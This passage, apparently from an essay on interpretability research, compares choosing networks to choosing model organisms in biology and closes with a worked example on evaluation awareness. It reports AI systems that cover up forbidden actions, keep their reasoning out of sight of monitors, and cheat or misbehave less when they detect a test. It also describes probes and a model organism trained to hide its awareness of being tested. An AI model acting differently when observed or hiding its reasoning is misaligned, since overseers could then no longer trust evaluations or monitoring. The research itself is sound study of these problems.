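3. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, or 2. The score for the second position is the reverse, −2. The network correctly chooses the first position.

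The trained network does nearly the same, but two quantities that should be equal agree only to about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes when the two numbers are almost the same. From the geometry, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples to estimate the rate as accurately.

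### How much an explanation may assume

An explanation could also cheat by listing what the network does in every case. To prevent this, ARC counts how much an explanation has to look up in the weights, using a measure it calls surprise accounting. Checking something that could have gone either way, such as whether a weight is positive, costs one bit. For the ten-parameter network, the signs and sizes of the weights cost 14 bits, four further comparisons cost 4, and two near-equalities of one part in 2¹¹ cost 11 each. The total is

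14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits.

ARC calls an explanation full if this total, plus any remaining surprise about the accuracy, is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Nobody can measure that number exactly, but 40 bits is plausible here because training probably had to make those quantities nearly equal. By this standard, ARC is fairly comfortable saying it fully understands the network.

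### From 32 parameters to 432

| Numbers in the list | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Does ARC fully understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | over 99.99% | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | no |

The 32-parameter network is the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands. Even at this size, a case-by-case explanation would have been too long, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover several cases at once. Their estimate of the network's accuracy was about as efficient as sampling.

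The number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list, so for the 432-parameter network the researchers looked for meaningful neurons instead of working through every case. One neuron holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Three more neurons track a maximum, two of them with one earlier number left out. Tracking maxima with different numbers left out is a sensible way to do the task, because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

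Using this idea, they built a 22-neuron network by hand that reaches 99%, better than the trained network. But this doesn't explain the trained network, because most of its other 11 neurons have dense connections that don't fit such a description, and small errors in the approximations add up. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still presented it as a surprisingly difficult target for models of this kind.

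Most interpretability researchers would probably be satisfied with identifying clear roles for five of the 16 neurons, testing those roles by altering activations, and publishing a circuit. ARC's stricter standard makes sense if the aim is to rule out rare failures. Sampling is unlikely to find an error that occurs once in a billion inputs, but reasoning from the weights might reveal it. A researcher who only wants to know how the network usually finds the second-largest number may not need to account for all 16 neurons.

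ARC also argues that fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. This is persuasive if the aim is complete understanding, but it doesn't follow that larger networks are harder to understand in every respect. A tiny network can be hard to understand because training produced an odd compromise among very few neurons.

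### Two laboratories change course

Some teams that once hoped to explain large models completely have changed their priorities. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. That team's main goal had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact, but it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

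Lindsey gives practical reasons. Researchers have long monitored models by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without writing the reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. In some incidents, AI systems have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but methods that translate internal activity into text have made progress. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on these methods, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

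This is a decision about priorities, and most of the reasons for it would apply even if the older programme had been going well. It is still informative, because Anthropic had more access to its own models than almost anyone else, and more reason to want a complete account of them.

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are much more hopeful. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had given up on neurons because of cases like one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons were easy to interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image network studied heavily in the field's early years. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in the network's design. The essay reports that ordinary design improvements make 99%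 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same network size and training data. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests whether short descriptions of neurons in language models are good enough to predict when the neurons will fire.

If this holds up, it will make networks much easier to analyze. But by 2013 worm biologists had found roles for most types of neuron and still could not say what most of the connections did. Researchers could likewise have a good description of every neuron in a language model without knowing what most of its connections do. That description alone would also not give ARC the estimate it wants of how often the whole model fails.

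### When a small system is worth finishing

A complete description is most valuable for ruling things out. Chalfie could exclude neurons with no short route from the touch sensors to the muscles, and Creamer could show that false wiring predicted the worm's responses badly. Nanda and colleagues could test their account of modular addition on every possible input. Small networks are therefore the right choice for claims that something is absent or rare, such as that a network has no second route to an answer or that it almost never fails.

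Most claims in interpretability are not of that kind. Someone who wants to know how a model chooses a rhyme needs a model that rhymes well, and can leave most of its other behaviour unexplained. All of the model's connections are already known, so switching to a smaller model would not reveal any more of them, and the smaller model might not rhyme. Researchers on such a project would do better to measure the behaviour carefully and alter activations under many different conditions. Worm biologists began doing the equivalent on a large scale only decades after they had their map.

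## Where trained networks differ from animals

The worm gene *ced-9* resembles the human gene *BCL2* because both descend from a gene in a common ancestor. This gave biologists some reason to expect that a discovery about cell death in worms would matter for people. Two language models usually have no common ancestor to justify a similar expectation. Trained networks also differ from animals in how easily researchers can read, copy, build and replace them, and these differences do not all favour the same way of choosing what to study.

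### Resemblance without descent

Levy and Currie (2015), in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, ask what justifies applying a finding to an untested species. Sometimes the justification is circumstantial. For example, sodium and potassium had similar effects in other species, which suggested that the squid axon's mechanism was not unique to squid.

In other cases, biologists justify the inference by shared ancestry. The colossal squid weighs about half a ton and lives too deep to study alive, so the biologists Rosa and Seibel estimated its metabolic rate from measurements on smaller squids of the same family. They concluded that it needs far less food than other top predators in the southern oceans, and probably waits for its prey instead of chasing it. Because the squids are related, Rosa and Seibel did not have to show first that the animals' metabolisms were alike.

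Levy and Currie consider inference from ancestry practically unique to biology. It works because organisms pass on their traits with high fidelity and the most basic traits tend to change least. Interpretability researchers mostly have only circumstantial evidence that two networks share a circuit, such as similar architecture or training text. They have no well-tested theory of how alike the networks must be in these respects to develop the same circuit.

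When separately trained networks repeatedly form the same features and circuits, the closest biological parallel is convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages arrive at the same solution, as bats and dolphins did with echolocation. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) draws this comparison and adds that a recurring circuit is a more specific coincidence than a shared ability, perhaps more like the same mutation arising several times. Such convergence does happen, as with induction heads, but researchers have to establish it case by case.

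Some networks do descend from others. A fine-tuned model starts from another model's weights and changes them with further training, so it inherits circuits from that model. A distilled model, like the two smaller Gemma 2 models, learns to imitate another model's outputs without inheriting its weights, so it may produce the same behaviour through different circuits.

Family trees can also be misleading. Levy and Currie mention that bacteria pick up genes from unrelated bacteria, which makes their lineages hard to trace and weakens inferences from one species to another. Similarly, text written by one language model can end up in another's training data, so two model families may resemble each other for a reason nobody recorded.

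The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that animal model organisms belong to well-defined groups with a shared evolutionary history, which limits how far a result might extend and which features it might be about. Deep neural networks share no such history with any animal, which helps to explain why Hardalupas, in 2021, classed networks that stand in for minds as Krogh organisms.

A researcher who studies one network to learn about other networks, instead of about minds, has an obvious class to generalise to, such as transformers trained on large amounts of text. But the researcher is still guessing which of the class's defining features matter, and it is easy to guess wrong. Mamba, for example, has no attention heads but shares a circuit with transformers.

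The lack of common descent among trained networks therefore weakens one argument for studying a shared network. Researchers can still pool their tools and results, but they cannot expect a finding in Gemma to hold in Claude as confidently as Morgan expected his findings in flies to hold in moths. This matters less when researchers choose a system for its access, because Krogh's approach already called for comparing systems.

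### What counts as access

To a physiologist, a system is accessible if it can be measured. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) points out that researchers can get the responses of all the neurons in an artificial network to as many stimuli as they like. Every open-weight model that fits on the available computers is therefore accessible in this sense, so the advice to choose an accessible system rules out very little.

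The hard part is interpreting the measurements. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an attempt to translate activations into words. The researchers trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Closer reconstructions earn a greater reward. The descriptions became more informative during training, but the training does not explicitly reward true or readable ones, so the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods.

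How accessible a network is depends mostly on how much expert time it takes to explain. That time has been scarce, which is one reason researchers have preferred small networks and narrow tasks. This reason weakens if AI systems can do the analysis.

Some of the analysis is already very cheap. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes what a sparse autoencoder feature responds to, writes test cases, measures the activations and revises its hypothesis, repeating this cycle four times. For each feature, this took 13 calls to a small language model and cost $0.006. At that rate, explaining all 131,072 features in one of the larger Gemma Scope dictionaries would cost less than $800. With the most capable models, it still cost less than $0.13 per feature. But the comparison covered only 26 features, and labeling a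 feature explains much less than an account of a circuit would.

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested whether agents choose features well. They gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as the Portuguese language, and asked them to find the best feature for each in a dictionary of that size. The agents wrote their own test texts and decided when to stop. The experimenters then compared their choices with reference features that human experts had selected:

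| Measure | Best agent | Experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| How often a text with the concept activates the feature more than a control text does | about 96% | about 99% |
| How much amplifying the feature makes the model's replies express the concept, on a scale of 0 to 4 | 1.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Overall score | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The control texts included near misses, such as English texts about Portuguese. The agents were nearly as good as experts at finding a feature that correlates with a concept, but much worse at finding one that changes what the model writes. They also often misread their own measurements. Some of the reference features came from public presets for steering a model, so the experts' lead in steering may partly reflect how those features were chosen. Even so, a feature that only correlates with a concept is weak evidence of how the model works.

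It is also hard to tell when an agent's explanation is right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studied agents that design and run their own experiments on circuits, and found that apparent agreement with human explanations hid deeper problems with the evaluation. Agreement proves little if the human explanation is incomplete, as it is for GPT-2's indirect-object circuit.

Researchers also disagree about whether agents benefit from looking inside a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, reports no clear gains for agents from current tools such as activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents equipped with their translator did better than the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Both results may be right, since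 they concern different tools.

Making analysis faster and easier mainly helps people who want to start from a behaviour they care about. They can try many prompts and models, and have less reason to settle for a behaviour because they can guess in advance how the network produces it. But someone still has to check the explanations, so simple systems remain important for testing the agents that do the analysis on problems where people already know the answer.

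### Exact copies and repeated training

Everyone who downloads a trained network gets exactly the same weights, whereas flies vary a little even within a standardised strain. An experimenter can also disable part of the network, restore it a moment later and try something different, with no injury or learning from the first experiment to affect the second.

Trained networks can be copied exactly, which removes much of the work that made shared organisms valuable in biology. A stock centre for networks needs little more than a website, and an obscure network is as easy to distribute as a famous one. But every copy of GPT-2 small is the same individual, whereas a laboratory stock of flies is a population. If a hundred laboratories confirm a circuit in GPT-2 small, they have shown that their experiments are repeatable, but they have still studied only one network.

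Researchers can produce more individuals by retraining a network from new random seeds. Suppose a circuit appears in all ten versions of a small Pythia model. If a quarter of all training runs failed to produce it, the chance of seeing it in all ten would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Its presence in all ten is therefore good evidence that the circuit is common, but weak evidence that it is inevitable. For the largest models, even a second run is usually too expensive.

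Researchers can also repeat the training with one thing changed, which evolutionary biologists can seldom do with evolution. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) describes an example from Jarvis and colleagues, in which a small network has to sort four points into two classes. In two of the three coordinates, each class occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the classes. The third coordinate separates them by a gap that researchers can adjust. If the gap is large, the network uses the third coordinate, with two neurons. If the gap is small, the network ignores that coordinate and assigns a neuron to each point.

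Both versions sort the points correctly, and their training differs only in the size of the gap, so similar architecture and similar data don't guarantee the same mechanism. The experiment also shows that researchers can test whether a circuit depends on a feature of the training data by varying that feature in a small network. This is Krogh's comparative method with much better controls, and it strengthens the case for choosing systems by access, provided that access includes being able to retrain the network.

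### Networks built to order

Krogh expected physiologists to depend on zoologists to find them suitable animals. Interpretability researchers can build suitable networks themselves.

The most extreme method skips training. Tracr, a tool that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) describe in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, converts a program written in a special language into the weights of a transformer. Researchers know the algorithm because they wrote it, so they can test whether an interpretability method recovers it from the weights, much as Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a known chip.

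A compiled network is useful for testing interpretability methods, but it is poor evidence of how trained networks work. In Levy and Currie's terms, it is closer to a theoretical model, which researchers construct and know well, than to an organism drawn from a population. Its weights are easy to explain because the compiler made them that way, so they don't show what training produces. A method that fails on a compiled network is suspect, but one that succeeds may still fail on a trained network, where several functions share the same neurons.

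OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are a compromise because they learn from data, but under a restriction that keeps them simple. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had just a few connections.

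They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability. The remaining circuits were about a sixteenth of the size of those in ordinary, "dense" models that predict code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections:

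1. Early in the network, one unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models, and found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Even in these sparse models, explaining a circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team chose three that looked simple.

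Sparsity also seems to fail the test that Bolker's rule suggests, because forbidding most connections directly affects which circuits a network can form. A sparse model might therefore solve a task in a way that no dense model would.

One experiment counts against this worry. Another of the circuits closes lists in Python code, including nested ones. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model fail to close the outer list. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This doesn't prove that the models share a mechanism, but the error is odd enough to make that more likely.

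Gao and colleagues also connected sparse and dense models more directly, by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a particular dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to resemble the one for a single mark, and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, and they call the results preliminary. They hope to build a series of "interpretable model organisms" as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for the same circuits in larger dense models. By the biologists' definition, these would be nearer to Krogh organisms, because they would be studied for their ease of analysis.

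Automated analysis also works better on sparse networks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time, found where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They accepted the rule only if it worked on text the language model had not seen. In OpenAI's sparse model, about 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that passed this test. The share was 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, 1.5% in its dense counterpart, and 0.4% in the smallest Pythia.

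These two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and learned from the same kind of text. The gain is large, though about nine in ten of the sparse model's remaining weights still have no reliable description of this kind. Custom-built networks make the case for choosing what to study by how easily it can be studied stronger than it ever was in biology, but they also make it more tempting to explain a network that exists only because it is easy to explain.

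### Models that last months

In September 2026, Tan and colleagues had some of the newest AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, investigate Gemma 2, a model from 2024. They had good reasons to choose Gemma 2, which comes with a public set of sparse autoencoders and a catalogue of features that people have already examined, but it was two years older than the systems studying it.

The historian Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remarked that organisms can outlive the research programmes that used them. In interpretability, new models arrive so quickly that a research programme usually has to outlast the network it studies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published findings from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026, and by September Tan and colleagues were testing Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

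A trained network is stored as a file of weights that needs no care, whereas a fly stock dies unless someone keeps moving it to fresh food. But the target system changes much faster in interpretability than in biology. Humans have changed little since Morgan bred his first white-eyed fly, so a century of work on flies is still relevant to them. A researcher who spends three years on one language model may find that the models people use by then differ from it in design, training and ability.

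New networks keep replacing old ones, which is probably the most serious difference for people who want the field to study a shared model, because their argument depends on work accumulating. Some findings last longer than others. Researchers worked out induction heads in toy models in 2021 and were still finding them in much newer models in 2025, whereas a catalogue of one model's features is of little use for the next. It therefore makes sense to share procedures as well as what they produce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released the code for training their translator, along with trained versions for popular open models, so other researchers can make one for future networks.

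### A target that only its owner can open

Medical researchers use mice partly because they cannot do the same experiments on people, but developers can experiment directly on their own language models. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic studied the model itself rather than a smaller network. It translated the model's activations into text and found cases where they represented the situation as a test but the model's output did not mention this.

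Levy and Currie note that when biologists can examine the target organism directly, they no longer use the model organism as a basis for inference, only as a guide to what to look for. The owner of a closed model can examine it directly too. If someone reports a circuit in an open-weight model such as Gemma, Anthropic's researchers can check whether Claude has it. This favours the critics of convenient preparations, who want researchers to study the system they care about.

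Most researchers do not have the weights of the systems they care about. They have to study open-weight models and argue that the results carry over, or trust the owner's findings, as with DeepMind's study of Chinchilla. Closed weights increase the need for good model systems, especially a shared one, because outsiders can check one another's work only on an open network.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it could not release all the relevant information publicly because some is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. The arrangement should make the company's safety claims easier to trust, but it does much less to help a university group repeat an experiment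 on Claude's activations.

### Behaviours that small models lack

A small open model is useful for studying a behavior only if the model exhibits it. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* noted in 2021 that basic arithmetic seemed to appear abruptly in language models at about 10 billion parameters, and suggested that the larger models might use a different strategy. Anyone studying a much smaller model at the time could not have investigated this ability.

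That threshold was not fixed. Kantamneni and Tegmark later studied addition in models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Abilities that once required a very large model often appear later in smaller ones, so the rapid turnover of models, which makes it harder for researchers to share model organisms, also makes more behaviours available for study.

The behaviours that matter most for safety tend to appear first in the newest and largest models, most of which are closed. Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic has seen a similar trend in its own models. To study how a model solves hard problems without writing down its reasoning, a researcher needs a model that can do so. Weight-sparse transformers cannot yet, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that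 cannot be described simply.

The strongest reason to start with the behaviour is that researchers can't learn how it works from a model that lacks it, however much access they have to that model. Similarly, Long could not have learned how singing mice take turns by studying ordinary laboratory mice. Small models are still useful for studying parts of a behaviour, such as copying a name or keeping track of a number, if there is evidence that the large model uses those parts.

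### Networks as model organisms for the brain

Neuroscientists often use language models to predict recordings from human brains, and treat a good prediction as a sign that the model works like the brain. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, warns against this inference and proposes treating the models as model organisms instead. Like a mouse or a fly, a language model is a complex system that neuroscientists did not design to test a theory, so they have to find out how it works before they can use it to learn about the brain.

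Language models trained only on written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, even in regions that process basic features of speech. They can do this because they encode word length, and words with more letters usually have more sounds. When Toneva's group located the word-length information in a model and disrupted it, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. This experiment depends on access to the network's internals and would be very hard to do in a person.

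Toneva also suggests making the models more like brains by training them further on brain recordings of people listening to stories, which she calls brain-tuning. This partly answers Hardalupas, because it gives a network a definite connection to one kind of brain. The tuned models predict responses in new people and to new stories, and their predictions rely on more than word length. They therefore can't simply have memorised the recordings, but they might still match them through some other correlation that nobody has noticed.

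Whittington and Dorrell are more optimistic about how much networks and brains share. They argue that few biological details determine which algorithm a brain uses. Two of these are that neurons cannot fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy. Under these limits, the most energy-efficient way to represent two independent quantities is often to give each its own neuron. Networks trained with similar limits can develop units that behave like particular neurons in the brain, including grid cells. If Whittington and Dorrell are right, experiments on networks could replace some costly ones on animals. But they say their thesis is far from established, especially in areas such as vision, where nobody knows the underlying algorithm.

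Experiments on networks can't settle the matter by themselves either. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a precise account of a model's mechanism can generate hypotheses about the world outside the model, but that testing them takes evidence from elsewhere. Toneva's group recognised the word-length problem only because neuroscientists already understood the auditory cortex fairly well. The same mistake would be much harder to catch in less well understood parts of the brain.

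## Choosing a network and a behaviour step by step

The right network to study depends on the claim a researcher wants to make, because different claims need different evidence. Interpretability researchers have recently proposed ways to judge what an experiment can establish and whether a project is making progress.

### Five principles for inferring a mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu and colleagues look for the points at which neuroscientists and interpretability researchers have concluded too much. They start with a general caution that every result depends partly on the measurement. The outcome of activation patching, for instance, can change with the way the experimenter corrupts the prompt. They then propose five principles:

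1. Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. A mechanism may lie in single neurons, in features, in circuits or in patterns across many neurons. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode details of a task after leaving out the neurons that responded to them individually.
2. Distinguish the information a system holds from the information it uses. Many visual areas of the human brain carry information about an object's category, but only some of it predicts how people categorise the object.
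3. Find out what a part does, and not only that it matters. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song, yet birds recover from permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions downstream.
4. Work out how the parts depend on one another. When a mouse plans a movement, both halves of its brain show preparatory activity. After experimenters briefly silenced one side, the activity recovered, but after they silenced both, it did not recover in time. Each side can apparently restore the other.
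5. Look for what stays the same when conditions change, and revise the unit of explanation if necessary. If researchers train several sparse autoencoders separately, the individual features may differ while the broader sets of directions they cover recur.

Hu and colleagues expect researchers to return to these principles repeatedly, but they accept that one study may address only some of them. The principles narrow the choice of network without determining it. Researchers need to be able to change a network's activations to support a claim that it uses some information, and they need several networks to support a claim that a mechanism stays the same.

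### Proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team starts from the goal instead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers first choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and then a proxy task that gives measurable feedback on today's models. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star.

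The team learned this partly from its work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations, without knowing how much a given improvement mattered. It learned more from trying to use them. It had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" could score well on a benchmark and miss real deception.

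The team's main example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then steered the model by subtracting from its activations a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

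The 8% may not be the model's true rate. If the direction also carried concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened, but says it is important to check.

### Six steps

These proposals and the biological precedents suggest the following procedure, though nobody has shown that projects planned this way do better than others.

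1. Name the target system and the claim wanted about it. The squid axon supported a claim about how membranes produce spikes, but not one about how much energy a rat's spikes use.
2. Decide whether the problem needs one clear instance or a shared network. Bohr needed only his tortoise, whereas gene mapping gained from many laboratories working on the same flies.
3. Say what the easy system makes measurable that the target does not. If the answer is nothing, study the target.
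4. Fix the test of transfer before starting. Otherwise it is tempting to decide afterwards that whatever resemblance turned up was the important one.
5. Study some behaviours drawn at random beside the chosen one. This is a partial remedy for the streetlight problem, because it shows how often the method fails.
6. State what result would end the project. Without such a rule almost any outcome can count as a success, as the python's unusual intestine did for Krogh's principle.

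Evaluation awareness is a good example because researchers have studied it in both open and closed models. Suppose the choice is between a toy model, an open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters, and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's closed frontier model. The toy model, which is hypothetical, would be a small transformer trained on invented strings to answer in a different format whenever a string contained at least two of three cue symbols.

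### Naming the claim

Saying that a model recognises a test could mean that it holds information about being tested, mentions this, or acts differently as a result. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests treating evaluation awareness as a collection of partly related phenomena rather than a single property that a model has or lacks.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared these meanings in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. A common score for a probe is the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the best layer, every model's probe scored above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness in their text, and the probe's output for a prompt barely predicted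 which answers would show it. Steering a model along the probe's direction could still make it mention tests more often.

Closed models show a similar split. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so counting mentions alone would have suggested that awareness was falling.

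A probe can also detect a prompt's format rather than whether the prompt is a test. Most benchmark questions share a format, often with lettered options, that most ordinary requests lack. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, with benchmark questions as tests and users' requests as ordinary prompts. When a language model rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. After training on both kinds of prompt in both formats, it misclassified only 7.2%.

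That is strong evidence against the usual probe, but weaker evidence that the second probe detects testing. The tests and the ordinary requests still came from different datasets, so the second probe may have learned to tell the datasets apart.

A suitable claim for this project is therefore that Claude Mythos 5.2 has an internal signal that responds to the purpose of a prompt, not just its format, and that this signal changes what the model does. The toy model could show only that a network can merge several cues into one signal. The open-weight model could support the full claim about itself, but we would then have to show that the claim also holds for Claude Mythos 5.2.

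### What each network makes measurable

For an ordinary model, nobody knows which prompts it classified as tests. Asking the model changes its input, and a prompt's origin is not enough to tell, because some users also test chatbots. Checking a detector of this classification therefore requires one clear case where we can see how the model classified the prompt.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model organism from Qwen3.5-27B. They first trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it to stop discussing tests or the sign in its written reasoning. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the model produced the sign in 99.7% of answers. When it was told in its instructions that it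 was not being evaluated, it produced the sign in only 0.1%, so the sign did not depend only on the format of the questions.

The experimenters then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, using tools made from the original model:

| Method | Best median score over four sets of prompts |
|---|---|
| Probes | 0.66 |
| Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words | 0.72 |
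| Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations | 0.63 |

None was reliable. The scores on one set of prompts were also suspect, because the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", was almost enough to predict the sign.

This model is a Krogh organism with a narrow scope. The sign appears when a prompt looks like a test question, not when the model is suspicious about why someone is making a request. It was also rare when the model used tools as an agent. In one set of harmful agent tasks, it appeared in only 6.3% of answers, even when the instructions said that this was an evaluation. Researchers therefore cannot yet rely on this model to understand the realistic agent tests that companies run on frontier models.

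A shared network is better for finding out when recognition arises during training. Heidari and colleagues used the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 and found that the base models separated tests from ordinary prompts before any training as assistants. The first stage of that training changed the direction, and later stages hardly changed it. A toy model would allow more control, since researchers could run it on every string and retrain it with other cues.

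Outsiders studying the frontier model can change only its prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one task, but it is evidence of how a frontier model behaves, which no probe of a smaller model can show.

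Anthropic used readouts of Claude Mythos 5.2's internals to link test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. That effect is half of the claim in this case.

### Fixing the test of transfer

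Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, shows how easily a badly chosen test could give the wrong answer. The study applied probes to 11 models from three families and also asked each model directly whether a text came from a test. These are eight of them:

| Model | Depth at which the probe worked best (1 is the last layer) | Probe score | Accuracy when asked |
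|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.03 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.38 | 0.87 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.69 | 52% |

A researcher who found the signal near the end of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen might check the same depth in the largest Qwen and wrongly conclude that the signal was missing. There was little reason to expect the depth to transfer, since it is a parameter, like the squid's sodium entry ratio. A test that required only a good probe at some layer would be too lenient, because a probe that detects format instead of the signal could pass it.

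A better check is to subtract the signal. The researcher predicts that this will change behaviour in tests more than subtracting a random direction of the same size, and will have little effect on ordinary requests in the same format. Anyone with an open-weight model can run this experiment, but only Anthropic can run it on Mythos. For the toy model, the prediction to carry over would be that a single intervention removes the response to all the cues at once.

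The researcher should also decide in advance which networks to include. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covered 15 models from four families but excluded Qwen, whose results looked anomalous and may have been contaminated by benchmark data. Manek included Qwen, found no sign of simple memorisation, and did not see evaluation awareness rise steadily with size. The exclusion may have been reasonable, but dropping a family because of its results makes the remaining families a weaker test of the trend.

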